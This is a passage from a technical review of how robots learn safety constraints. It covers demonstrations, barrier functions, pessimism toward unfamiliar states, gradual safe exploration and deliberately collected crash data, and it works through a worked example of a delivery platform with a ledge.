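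Peng and Billard tested the distance-based version on four simulated tasks. The thresholds were 0.12 for a two-dimensional reaching task, 0.03 for a three-dimensional one, 0.01 for a limit on a robot arm's velocity, and 2.6 for an 18-dimensional running robot. For the last task they rescaled the dimensions to make them comparable, then guessed that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were unsafe and chose the threshold to match.

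With four demonstrations for the two-dimensional task and ten for the three-dimensional one, the resulting policies almost never entered the obstacles. With 30 demonstrations for the velocity limit, the method broke the true limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28% for the method of Anwar and colleagues. For the running robot, its learned constraint overlapped with the true one more than any other method's did, although one competitor had fewer violations.

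The low violation rates came with many false alarms. In the three-dimensional task, the classifier identified 94% to 99.9% of the unsafe region, depending on how the researchers trained the policy, but only 42% to 48% of the region it labelled unsafe was unsafe. The distance rule can explain this. For example, a ten-metre shortcut might cross a two-metre-wide hole that the demonstration goes around. If all but the first and last metre of the shortcut lie beyond the distance threshold, the algorithm marks eight metres as unsafe when only the two metres over the hole are.

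Peng and Billard acknowledge that the results depend on the threshold and the distance measure, and that the threshold can be tricky to choose. The second step also limits the method, because once every route the policy takes has a lower reward than the demonstration, the filter removes them all and the algorithm stops finding unsafe states. Dangers that lie only on lower-reward routes therefore stay unmarked, and the classifier has to extrapolate there.

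### Boxes around the demonstrations

One-class learning models the safe examples and treats everything outside the region they cover as unsafe. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) does this with a tree that divides the expert's data into boxes. At each branch, the algorithm compares how the data is spread along every dimension, such as position or speed, and splits the dimension that best separates the clusters. An engineer can read the result as a list of rules, which is harder with a neural network. Other methods with a similar aim fit a barrier function to safe demonstrations.

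In a small navigation example, the expert travels along the bottom of a square and then up the right side. The tree encloses this path in two boxes, and the area outside them gives six rules. Most of these forbid harmless places, so Baert and colleagues train a reward-seeking agent, count how often it breaks each rule, and delete the rules it rarely breaks. The only remaining rule forbids the area above the bottom box, which the agent would otherwise cut through.

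This pruning relies on the same reasoning as the search for shortcuts and can miss the same dangers. One of the deleted rules forbids everything to the right of the expert's path. If there were a sheer drop there, pruning would change the tree's classification of it from unsafe to safe.

Baert and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for trusting the boxes, which assumes that the safe set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. They claim that a union of boxes is always convex, but the two boxes in their example form an L, which is not convex. The support for the method therefore comes from its test results. In two simulated tasks with hazards, reaching a goal and pushing a box to a goal, agents trained with the learned rules came close to the expert in both reward and cost.

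The rules transferred well between robots doing the same task, but poorly between tasks. A simulated robot that learned its rules from goal-reaching demonstrations earned a reward of 13.9 on that task, with a true cost of 27.9. When it reached for goals using rules learned from a pushing task, its cost fell to 4.5, but its reward fell to 0.5. Using the goal-reaching rules for pushing raised the cost from 26.2 to 54.5. Rules learned on one task can therefore be too strict or too lenient for another.

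### Demonstrations from several tasks

Demonstrations of different tasks can correct a learner that wrongly treats a safe place as forbidden. An expert who goes to the kitchen never enters the workshop, so a learner might conclude that the workshop is forbidden. A second expert who works in the workshop shows that it is safe. Each new task can also reveal a danger that did not block the earlier routes, as the second journey did for B2 in the small grid.

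Kim and colleagues build a method on this idea. Their algorithm trains a policy for each task to earn reward under a shared constraint. It then adjusts the constraint to penalise the policies' behaviour as much as possible relative to the experts'. It repeats these two steps, using the combined data from all tasks each time.

They tested it on a four-legged robot in a simulated maze. The robot could walk through the walls but incurred a cost for every step inside one. The ten tasks had different goals or starting points. A network trained on a single task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Training ten separate networks and taking the average or maximum of their outputs did not work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. Joint training probably helps because one task's demonstrations contradict the false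 walls that another task suggests, whereas separate networks have already learned those walls by the time their outputs are combined.

Recovering the exact constraint takes far more variety. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, provided that no expert's behaviour is a mixture of the others' and that the constraint limits the reward each expert can obtain. For the grid of 12 cells with four moves in each, that means 48 experts.

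A weaker guarantee can also be proved, and it is more useful in practice. If the tasks are a random sample from some distribution, a constraint learned from enough of them will be nearly as safe as the experts' behaviour, on average, over new tasks from that distribution. The developers then do not need to know the constraint in places where no task leads. But an average can hide a rare failure, and the guarantee does not apply if the tasks change. If every job so far has been on the west side of the platform, the guarantee does not cover the first delivery to the east ledge.

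### When the expert has other reasons

All the inferences from shortcuts require a known reward. Suppose that, on the platform, the engineers assume the expert wants the shortest route, but the expert also dislikes the noise of driving over gravel. The expert drives round the gravel, and an algorithm that minimises distance labels the gravel dangerous. The correct reward would explain the detour without a constraint.

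One remedy is to learn the reward first, from behaviour that the constraint does not affect. Scobee and Sastry did this by also recording their volunteers walking through the space without the obstacle. Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DEMONSTRATE*, use a similar design for a robot arm, because estimating the objective and the constraint together is difficult and often ambiguous. For each task, they learn the objective from demonstrations in which avoiding the unsafe region does not change the best route, and the constraint from demonstrations in which it does. However, someone has to sort the demonstrations, which requires knowing roughly where the unsafe region is. The method is therefore practical for an obstacle on a table but not for a danger that nobody has noticed, such as a drop.

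The assumption of a near-optimal expert is easier to relax, at least for small errors. Chou and colleagues let the developer specify that a demonstration costs at most $1+\delta$ times as much as the best safe route. Only trajectories that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$ then count as certainly unsafe. In the small grid, the five-step detour still proves that the three-step route is blocked as long as $5/(1+\delta)>3$, so the expert could be up to 66% worse than optimal. If the direct route cost as much as 4.5 steps, an allowance of just over 11% would invalidate the proof.

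Kim and colleagues added random noise to their expert's actions. Their method no longer recovered the true constraint exactly, but the policy it produced was as safe as the expert and earned more reward.

Habit is more harmful than noise because it biases every demonstration in the same direction. Suppose the top and bottom routes in the grid are equally short and safe, but the expert always takes the top one because roadworks once closed the other. Under the maximum-entropy model, with the straight route already forbidden, one trip along the top has a probability of 50% if the bottom route is allowed and 100% if it is forbidden. After 20 trips, the data is about a million times more likely if the bottom route is forbidden, and more demonstrations from the same expert strengthen this wrong conclusion.

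The integer program of Chou and colleagues would not make this mistake, because the bottom route is no shorter than the demonstrated one. But if the old roadworks had closed a shorter route, the program would mark at least one cell on it as unsafe, unless the allowance $\delta$ were large enough to cover the difference. Peng and Billard's filter also accepts routes equal in length to the demonstration, so their method could mark the bottom route as unsafe in either case. Demonstrations from people with different habits would help, but colleagues trained by the same instructor may share the same habits.

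Such errors are false alarms, which slow the robot down. An expert who takes a risk and comes to no harm causes the opposite error, in which a danger is labelled safe. Scobee and Sastry require every demonstration to respect a constraint completely, since a single violation prevents their algorithm from learning it. The integer program is just as strict, because it sets every demonstrated cell to safe. If an expert once drove across the corner of the west ledge without falling, both methods would treat that corner as safe, no matter how many other drivers had detoured around it.

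## Should unfamiliar states be treated as unsafe?

An expert's detours give no evidence about the east ledge, because no recorded trip would have been shorter across it. Developers can handle such cases by treating any state unlike the data as unsafe until there is evidence that it is safe. Researchers call this pessimism, and they apply it by raising the estimated cost wherever the data gives little evidence. On the platform, the log stops 12 metres from the west edge and the east ledge begins at 19 metres, so the rule keeps the robot off the ledge and also off seven metres of safe floor.

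Developers can build the rule into the labels, into the training objective of a cost critic, or into a measure of the model's uncertainty.

### A ring of unsafe labels

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, learn a barrier function $h$ from recordings of an expert who never leaves the safe set. They draw a small ball around every recorded state and treat the union of the balls as the known region. They then surround this region with a ring of fixed width and label every state in the ring unsafe. Nobody has to visit the ring, since a computer can fill it with points. Training looks for a function with

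$$h(x_i)\ge\gamma_s\ \text{ at recorded states}\qquad\text{and}\qquad h(x_j)\le-\gamma_u\ \text{ at ring points}$$

where $\gamma_s$ and $\gamma_u$ are small positive margins. A further condition requires the expert's recorded actions to satisfy the barrier inequality, with an allowance for errors in the dynamics model and the sensors.

A finite number of points cannot cover the whole ring, so the proof also limits how quickly $h$ may change. If $h$ changes by at most $L$ per metre and every place in the ring is within $r$ metres of a labelled point, then $h$ is at most $-\gamma_u+Lr$ anywhere in the ring, which is negative if $r<\gamma_u/L$. With $\gamma_u=0.05$ and $L=0.5$, every place in the ring has to be within 10 centimetres of a labelled point. If $\gamma_s$ is also 0.05, $h$ takes at least 20 centimetres to fall from $\gamma_s$ to $-\gamma_u$, so the algorithm no longer requires $h$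 to be positive at recorded states closer than this to the ring points.

On the platform, the ring might cover the floor from 12 to 13 metres. A robot that starts in the known region would have to cross the ring to reach the ledge, and the barrier condition prevents this. Beyond 13 metres there are no labels. If somebody set the robot down at 16 metres, its barrier function would return whatever the network extrapolates, which could be positive.

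The guarantee also requires dense data. A grid with ten points along each dimension has 100 points in two dimensions, 10,000 in four and $10^{18}$ in eighteen. Sampling the ring is often impractical too, so in their tests Lindemann and colleagues instead relabel the outermost recorded states as unsafe. To find these states, the algorithm lists the $k$ nearest neighbours of every state and counts how many lists each state appears on. States at the edge of the data appear on fewer lists than states in the middle.

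Lindemann and colleagues tested their method on keeping a simulated car in its lane, with the cut-off set so that 40% of the safe states became unsafe examples. The share is high partly because more of a space lies near its edge as the number of dimensions grows. The region within a tenth of the width from the edge makes up 36% of a square but 59% of a four-dimensional cube, and the car's state has four dimensions. On a second course, which had supplied no training data, one run ended in a collision. Lindemann and colleagues concede that meeting all the conditions of their theorem may be impossible in practice, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to a car like this one.

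### Unlikely actions as a source of unsafe examples

It is hard to construct camera images that lie just outside the data, because nobody knows what they would look like. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (*In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, 2023) instead use unusual actions to generate unsafe examples. They first train a network to imitate the recorded actions, which gives a probability density for every action in every state. For each recorded state, they draw random actions and keep those with a density below a threshold. A learned dynamics model then predicts the state one step after each of these actions, and the predicted states become the unsafe examples. Machine-learning researchers call such artificial examples contrastive samples.

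The loss has three parts:

$$\frac{w_s}{N_s}\sum_{\text{safe}}\bigl[\epsilon_s-h(x)\bigr]^+ +\frac{w_u}{N_u}\sum_{\text{contrastive}}\bigl[\epsilon_u+h(x)\bigr]^+ +\frac{w_a}{N_s}\sum_{\text{safe}}\bigl[\epsilon_a-\dot h(x,u)-\alpha(h(x))\bigr]^+$$

Here $[\cdot]^+$ turns negative numbers into zero, each $w$ is a weight, each $\epsilon$ is a margin and each $N$ is a number of examples. The first part raises $h$ on recorded states until $h$ exceeds the margin, and the second lowers $h$ on the contrastive samples. The third penalises recorded actions $u$ that break the barrier condition.

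Castañeda and colleagues tested the method on a robot crossing a room with a block in the middle, seen from above, and on a car in a corridor with four corners, seen through its own camera. The robot's controller headed straight for its goal and the car's drove forwards, so both needed a filter. The training data contained no collisions. Two rival filters also chose the action closest to the controller's, but one allowed only actions to which the imitation network gave a high probability, and the other allowed only actions for which several dynamics models predicted similar outcomes. The table gives the share of time in collision, which for the robot includes time outside the room. For each rival, it shows the best of the three published settings.

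| Filter | Robot in a room | Car in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Likely actions only | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Agreement between models | 42.9% | 78.6% |

The barrier also changed the controller's actions less than the best setting of the likely-actions filter did. One reason may be that the filter rejects any unusual action, while a barrier function rejects only actions that reduce $h$ too quickly.

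Tabbara and Sibai later obtained much worse results with the same method. In their navigation task, an agent with this filter collided in every run when a simple goal-seeking controller steered it. With two controllers trained by imitation it rarely collided, but it reached the goal in fewer than 10% of runs. They attribute this to clashing labels. Where recorded trajectories lie close together, an unusual action from one of them often leads to a state on another, which is then both a safe example and an unsafe one. Suppose that both margins are 0.1 and the two labels carry equal weight. The state's total loss is then

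$$[0.1-h]^+ + [0.1+h]^+=0.2$$

for every $h$ between −0.1 and 0.1, so the two labels cancel and leave the sign of $h$ undecided.

How the data was collected probably matters too. Castañeda and colleagues recorded a robot taking random actions and discarded the trajectories with collisions, so an action was unusual mainly if it led into the block or out of the room. Tabbara and Sibai recorded an agent heading for a goal, so most actions that didn't head toward the goal were unusual everywhere, including in the middle of safe ground.

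### A downward push instead of a label

Tabbara and Sibai's own method, the conservative barrier function, avoids the clash by not labelling unfamiliar states at all. From each safe state $x$, the algorithm samples random actions $v$ and predicts the next state $x'_v$ for each. It adds this term to the loss:

$$\frac{w_c}{N}\sum_{x}\tau\ln\sum_{v}e^{h(x'_v)/\tau}$$

The inner expression is a soft maximum, a smooth function that approaches the highest of the values $h(x'_v)$ as $\tau$ gets smaller. Training lowers it, mostly by reducing the highest values. If three predicted states have values of 2, 0.5 and −1 and $\tau$ is 1, the first receives 79% of the downward push. If that state is familiar and safe, the ordinary loss raises its value again as soon as it falls below the margin, but nothing does this for an unfamiliar state.

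In the navigation task, an ordinary learned barrier function already prevented every collision, so the extra term made little difference. It helped more when the agent had only images. Without a filter, two controllers trained by imitation collided in 36% and 22% of runs. An ordinary barrier function reduced these rates to 6% and 16%. The conservative one reduced both to zero, and the agent still reached the goal in 86% and 94% of runs. With 50 runs per combination, zero collisions puts the upper limit on the true collision rate at about 6% by the rule of three, or higher if the runs were not independent.

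Tabbara and Sibai's results for a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit show that a filter without pessimism can make a robot less safe. Averaged over five controllers, the cost was 1.49 without a filter, where anything below 1 counts as safe. The ordinary barrier function raised it to 2.34, and the conservative one lowered it to 0.59 with only a small loss of reward. The ordinary filter worked well on a hopping robot, so they suggest that the swimmer may have moved further from its training data. A filter changes what a robot does, so it can steer the robot into states where the filter is unreliable. Even the conservative version left one of the five controllers above the cost limit on both robots.

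### Labelling the moments before a crash

Another labelling problem arises when a log includes collisions. The collision itself is clearly unsafe, but a moment earlier the robot might still have been able to turn away. Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, leave the last nine steps before each collision unlabelled and use the barrier function to label them during training. An auxiliary network proposes the safest action, and a dynamics model predicts the state it leads to. The original state is labelled safe if the predicted state is familiar and has a positive barrier value, and unsafe otherwise. In simulation, this labelling starts only after the first tenth of training, because early barrier values are unreliable.

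The method judges familiarity with two classifiers that share all their layers except the last. Their thresholds for calling a state safe are 0.1 and 0.9, and a state is familiar if both outputs are above their thresholds. This test catches states where the classifiers are unsure, but it would pass an unsafe state that both confidently classify as safe. If their outputs matched those of the straight-line platform classifier, both would put the probability that the east ledge is safe close to 1, and the ledge would count as familiar.

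Yu and colleagues also disagree with the third part of Castañeda and colleagues' loss, which applies the barrier condition to every recorded action so that as many actions are permitted as the data allows. Yu and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when the recordings come from several drivers of different skill. A barrier function needs only one good action in each state, and a careless driver's action does not have to satisfy the condition, so they apply the condition only to the action that the auxiliary network proposes.

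A wheeled robot learned from 40 minutes of manual driving around pedestrians, about 25 of which came from failed runs. In 30 test runs, it succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 46.7% with a standard learned barrier function and 80% to 86.7% with three conventional navigation systems. The improvement over the standard version cannot be attributed to the pessimistic labels alone, because that version also lacked the auxiliary network and made less use of the failed runs. All the remaining failures involved pedestrians who moved in ways absent from the training data.

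### Raising the cost of unrecorded actions

A cost critic rates actions, so its designers can make it pessimistic about actions the data lacks. Bharadhwaj and colleagues do this by adding a term to the critic's usual training objective. Let $D$ be the stored experience, $\pi$ the current policy and $y$ the usual training target, which combines the recorded cost with the critic's estimate for the next state. The critic minimises

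$$\kappa\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\bigr]$$

The term in large brackets lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises those for actions the policy would choose. The weight $\kappa$ sets the strength of this effect.

A table with a separate entry for each state and action shows what this does. Suppose that in one state the action $a$ makes up a share $\beta(a)$ of the recorded actions, and the policy chooses it with probability $\pi(a)$. Setting the slope of the objective to zero gives

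$$Q(s,a)=y+\kappa\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right)$$

For example, the robot might have driven east on 1% of its visits to a point 12 metres from the west edge, and west on the rest. Suppose the policy now chooses east half the time because there are parcels in the east. With $\kappa=0.01$, the estimated cost of driving east rises by $0.01\times49=0.49$, and that of driving west falls by 0.005. If the log had no eastward action, the estimate in the table would rise without limit. In a neural network, the weights shared between actions restrain this rise.

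This pessimism applies only to states in the stored experience, so like the ring it forms a fence at the edge of the data. It also depends on the current policy. If the policy stops choosing east, $\pi(a)$ falls to zero and the correction for that action becomes slightly negative. In principle, the fence could then weaken until the policy tries east again.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the critic on five simulated tasks. A point agent and a car avoided traps, a robot arm pushed a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot walked without falling. They report up to 50% fewer failures during training than with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. Two of those methods also approached zero failures, but took longer.

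A stricter budget led to fewer failures but slower learning. Quite a few failures remained even with a budget of zero, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the critic's large errors at the start of training, when it has seen few failures. Average failures fell below the chosen budget after about 500 episodes.

The rule for selecting actions may also contribute. The threshold for the critic's estimate, above which the agent draws another action, is

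$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(d-\hat V)$$

where $d$ is the budget for the probability of failure and $\hat V$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With $\gamma=0.99$, $d=0.03$ and $\hat V=0.01$, the threshold is 0.0002. With a budget of zero it can never be positive, so an action passes only if its estimate is zero or less. If none of the agent's 100 draws passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate. Choosing the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to select one that is too low, so a strict budget does not guarantee a cautious action.

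They also prove a bound on the probability of failure after each policy update:

$$P(\text{failure})\le d+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in $\hat V$, $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates, $\delta$ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected change in future cost that the new policy's actions cause in any state. Overestimation tightens the bound, which is the theoretical case for pessimism. But with $\gamma=0.99$ and both $\delta$ and $\epsilon_C$ at 0.01, the last term is about 14, while a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound is then informative only if $\Delta$ is about 0.14 or more.

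### Why several models can agree and still be wrong

Developers can also try to measure where a model is unreliable, usually with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. The networks should agree where the data determines the answer and differ elsewhere, so a wide spread in their outputs serves as a warning.

This can fail on the platform. Suppose two classifiers give log-odds of danger of $1-x$ and $2(1-x)$, where $x$ is the distance in metres from the west edge. Both label the whole log correctly. On the familiar west ledge, at $x=0.5$, they give probabilities of danger of 62% and 73%, a spread of 11 percentage points. On the east ledge, at $x=19.5$, which is dangerous but unvisited, both probabilities are below one in ten million, so the spread is almost zero and gives a weaker warning than on the west ledge.

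Measuring the spread in log-odds would help here, because the two networks output −18.5 and −37 at the east ledge. But the spread would be close to zero if both networks reverted to predicting 1%, the share of unsafe labels in the log. Members of an ensemble usually share their training data and architecture, so they can also revert to the same prediction.

In 2025, Seo and colleagues studied filters that relied on a world model, which sometimes predicted that a car entering danger would jump back to safety. They measured the world model's uncertainty about each prediction and used conformal calibration to set a limit on it. If the uncertainty exceeds the limit, the prediction counts as a failure, just like a known hazard. The filter plans ahead to avoid both, so it can intervene while the robot still has a familiar way out. This method suits the car example well because the error was in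 predicting what would happen next.

This approach works less well for the east ledge. The floor there is like the floor in the west, so every world model in an ensemble might correctly predict that the robot will arrive at 19.5 metres. The prediction would be certain and accurate, but the cost of being there would be unknown. Uncertainty about what happens next is therefore a poor substitute for uncertainty about what is dangerous, unless the danger also changes how the robot moves or what it sees.

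The filter that required agreement between dynamics models in the tests by Castañeda and colleagues may have had this weakness, since it barely reduced collisions. But it also had a design flaw, because if none of the 200 random actions it searched met the limit, it passed on the controller's original action unchanged. The results cannot separate the two explanations. Ensembles can still help, though they did less well in the tests by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, where a safety critic that used an ensemble in place of the pessimistic term was one of the slower methods.

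A filter can also compare its predictions with what happens and become more cautious as the errors grow. This makes it more reliable on ground the robot is already crossing, but it cannot prevent a first fall from the east ledge if every earlier prediction was accurate.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Most unfamiliar states on the platform are harmless, because there are seven metres of unexplored floor and only one metre of ledge. What counts as unfamiliar also depends on how the robot perceives its surroundings. Repainting the platform would make all of it unfamiliar to a robot with a camera, but would make no difference to a robot that senses only its position.

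Familiar states can be dangerous too. The robot has been to the west ledge 100 times, so a filter that only kept it close to its data would let it go back. Castañeda and colleagues therefore require safe demonstrations, and they exclude even states from which a crash is unavoidable.

An overly cautious method can lose most of the reward. Tabbara and Sibai compared their filter, the conservative barrier function, with FISOR, a method that learns from logged data and treats safety as a hard limit. On the swimming robot, FISOR had a cost of 0.01 and a reward of −0.08. A controller trained on safe demonstrations and combined with the filter had a cost of 0.03 and a reward of 0.45. Both costs are far below the limit of 1, so FISOR's extra caution brought little benefit.

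A pessimistic agent that keeps learning is especially prone to lasting false alarms, since it never collects the labels that would correct them.

A pessimistic method also needs a fallback for when every available action looks unsafe. Yu and colleagues let their controller report an error. The agent of Bharadhwaj and colleagues takes the action with the lowest estimated risk, and the rival filters in the tests by Castañeda and colleagues let the original action through. Stopping would be a good fallback on the platform, but a quadcopter in flight or a car on a motorway has no equally harmless option. A filter that brakes suddenly in unfamiliar surroundings can cause an accident.

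### Widening a known safe set step by step

An agent can give up some of this caution gradually if it can measure how close it is to danger. It starts in a region known to be safe, moves slightly beyond the places it has measured, takes another measurement, and repeats. Many such methods use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns an estimate and a standard deviation for every place. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them.

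Suppose that the robot has a sensor for its safety margin, the distance to the nearest ledge, which reads at most 1.5 metres. Before any measurement the model has an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. The similarity between two places $\ell$ metres apart is

$$k=e^{-\ell^2/8}$$

After one exact measurement $m$, the estimate at a distance $\ell$ is $mk$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-k^2}$. The robot may enter a place if the estimate minus two standard deviations is positive:

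$$mk-2\sqrt{1-k^2}>0$$

With $m=1.5$, this requires $k>0.8$, so the robot may go up to about 1.3 metres beyond a point it has measured. At 17.5 metres from the west edge, the sensor still reads 1.5, so the robot may go as far as 18.8 metres. If it stops at 18.5 metres, the sensor reads 0.5 and the permitted step shrinks to 0.49 metres, which keeps the robot just short of the ledge at 19 metres. By then it has explored nearly all the safe floor without falling.

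The method works here because the margin shrinks before the danger begins. If the sensor returned only "safe" or "unsafe", it would read "safe" until the robot was on the ledge. The formula for similarity also has to suit the terrain. If the engineers had assumed that similarity fell five times more slowly with distance, the first permitted step would have been 6.7 metres instead of 1.3. A step that long from 17.5 metres would have taken the robot over the edge.

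Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind assume a set of safe states and a default safe policy, and that their own critic needs neither. Without them, however, the agent fails early in training. Gradual expansion also cannot reach a safe area beyond a dangerous one, because every route passes through places the model would have to rule out.

### Assuming safety and accepting some falls

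The opposite approach is deliberate optimism, which treats every unvisited place as safe until a violation shows otherwise. Suppose ten cells of the platform are unexplored and three of them are unsafe. If outcomes never vary and the robot never forgets, it falls at most three times, once for each unsafe cell. Its map then has no missed dangers among the cells it tried and no lasting false alarms. A pessimistic robot would never have fallen, but it might never have used the seven safe cells.

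The bound no longer holds if the algorithm discards or forgets old violations. The bound also grows with the number of dangerous places, so for a robot with a camera it is useful only if the robot learns about many similar places from one fall.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a related result for their pessimistic critic. If the budget shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ as training goes on, the total number of failures in $T$ steps grows no faster than

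$$\sqrt{|S||A|T}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. Four times as much training then allows only twice as many failures, so the failure rate tends to zero. The total can still be high. With 100 states, four actions and a million steps, the expression equals 20,000, before multiplication by an unknown constant. A simulated robot can afford that many failures, but a real one usually cannot.

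### Which stance suits which task

The choice between caution and exploration depends on how often the agent would use what it learns. The earlier rule for setting a threshold compared one fall with one detour, but a false alarm that nobody checks causes a detour on every later trip. Suppose that the robot will make $n$ more trips past an unfamiliar place, and that a single visit would reveal whether the place is safe. Let $p$ be the probability that it is dangerous, $H$ the harm of a fall and $F$ the harm of one detour. Visiting has an expected harm of $pH$, and staying away has an expected harm of $(1-p)nF$. Staying away is better when

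$$p>\frac{nF}{nF+H}$$

If a fall is as bad as 99 detours and only one trip remains, the threshold is 1%, as before. With 1,000 trips remaining, it rises to 91%, and the robot should explore nearly everything. The same reasoning supports optimism in a simulator, where $H$ is close to zero, and for cheap robots that survive a fall.

If a fall destroys the only robot, $H$ must include all the work it would have done afterwards. Suppose losing the robot adds 10 detours' worth of harm for every remaining trip. Then $H=99F+10nF$, and the threshold stays below one in eleven however large $n$ becomes. Pessimism is easier to justify in such cases, and easier still when a fall could injure somebody. It is also reasonable for a robot that learns only from a fixed log and has a familiar way to do its job, because it would not use the new information. Gradual expansion suits tasks in between, where a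 violation would be serious but a sensor gives warning before it happens.

The probability $p$ should be based on why the place is missing from the log, not on the network's output there. If the operators always turned the robot back at 12 metres, $p$ should be well above the rate of danger elsewhere on the platform.

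## How can unsafe examples be produced without doing harm?

A robot that treats unvisited places as unsafe avoids seven metres of safe floor because its log has no data from the east side of the platform. A few labelled examples from the east ledge would let it use that floor and still avoid the drop, but the obvious way to get them is to drive a robot over the edge. To reduce the harm, some developers crash machines that can withstand the impact, some label states just short of a danger or collect records of past accidents, and some simulate failures with a learned model.

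### Crashing on purpose

For *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017), Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta crashed a small hobby drone 11,500 times over 40 hours of flight in 20 indoor environments. The drone took off, flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and picked another direction. Its protective hull was cheap and easy to replace, so a crash cost almost nothing.

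Labelling the images took almost no human work. An accelerometer recorded the moment of impact, and a program marked the first frames of each flight as safe and the last as unsafe, leaving out the middle. A network trained on these frames estimated whether the drone could safely fly straight ahead. To steer, the researchers also ran the network on the left and right parts of the camera image and turned the drone towards the side that looked safer.

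In six test environments, the network flew the drone an average of 22 to 115 metres before a collision. A controller that estimated depth from single camera images averaged 3 to 26 metres. Human pilots who saw only the camera image flew further than the network in four of the six environments. Near a glass door, the network averaged 28 metres and the depth controller 3, probably because depth estimates tend to miss glass, while the network's training crashes included collisions with it. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the unsafe examples, because the two controllers also differed in training data and in how they steered, and Gandhi and colleagues did not test a version of their network trained without crashes.

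The choice of crashes also matters. Gandhi and colleagues chose not to crash the drone by hand, because a pilot's intuition would influence which objects it hit. They also rejected existing navigation software, because it would have produced only the crashes that such software is prone to. Random straight flights miss crashes that happen only during a turn, so in a second round the drone flew with the learned policy and recorded where it still crashed.

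*BADGR* (2020) describes a ground robot that labels its own collisions and bumpy terrain in a similar way. It states the assumption behind all such methods, that the robot can experience the event and learn from it afterwards. This assumption fails if the robot drives off the platform.

Failures that a robot can survive take little time to label. For *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), one researcher labelled 1,300 real robot trajectories in about two and a half hours, or seven seconds each, by marking the frame in each after which everything counted as a failure.

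Deciding where the unsafe part of a trajectory begins is harder. Gandhi and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping the middle frames. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) labels an action unsafe if the agent can no longer recover after it, for example when a car keeps accelerating past the last point at which it could have braked in time. When it is unclear whether the agent can recover, a separate learning process tries to do so from the resulting state.

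Their network outputs several limits $c_i(a)$ on the action $a$ for each state, and a limit holds when $c_i(a)\le0$. The loss is

$$\max_i\,[c_i(a)]^+\ \text{ for a safe action,}\qquad \min_i\,[-c_i(a)]^+\ \text{ for an unsafe one}$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ turns negative numbers into zero. A safe action has to satisfy every limit, while an unsafe one has to break only one. Suppose there are two limits with values of −0.5 and 0.2. The loss is 0.2 if the action is safe, because it breaks the second limit, and zero if the action is unsafe.

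Testing for recovery means failing often, which is practical mainly in a simulator. Even there, someone usually has to write a program that violates the constraint on purpose. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, replace that program with an agent that learns varied behaviours without a task reward, then sort these into those that reach the goal and those that violate the constraint. They found it easy to generate plenty of data this way but hard to get a useful balance of the two kinds.

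A simulator also contains only the dangers its builders included, so if they forget the east drop, it will label a trip past the edge safe. Gandhi and colleagues add that policies trained in simulation transfer well to real flight only in simple scenes such as empty corridors.

### Stopping just short of the danger

A person who knows where a danger is can label the states around it, so no robot has to enter it. In *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022) call these states "potentially dangerous" and define them as a set the agent must pass through before reaching the danger. They train a barrier function to be negative on this set. As long as the policy satisfies the barrier condition, the set works like the ring of unsafe labels that Lindemann and colleagues use.

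On the platform, the set could be the strip between 18 and 19 metres from the west edge. Someone could carry the robot there, record what its sensors pick up and label it all unsafe. The robot would lose one metre of safe floor instead of seven. But the argument fails if the strip has a gap or if the robot can cross it in a single step. If two obstacles stand close together, their strips can also overlap and block a safe passage.

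Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing car and a simulated drone among moving obstacles. They compared it with a method that learned from the same kind of demonstrations but had no barrier function.

| Task | Collisions per 100 runs without the barrier | With the barrier | Runs that reached the goal, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 8 obstacles | 58 | 49 | 97% | 95% |
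| Car, 16 obstacles | 100 | 80 | 63% | 64% |
| Drone, 32 obstacles | 61 | 31 | 34% | 30% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the many remaining collisions to the training objective, which trades off the barrier condition against progress towards the goal, so the policy sometimes breaks the condition. The drone's collision rates varied widely, with standard deviations of 40 collisions per 100 runs without the barrier and 19 with it.

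A program that had the position of every obstacle chose the 1,024 near-danger states, all within a set distance of an obstacle. The test therefore does not show whether people can supply such states without leaving gaps, and they can't supply them for dangers they don't know about.

### Accidents that have already happened

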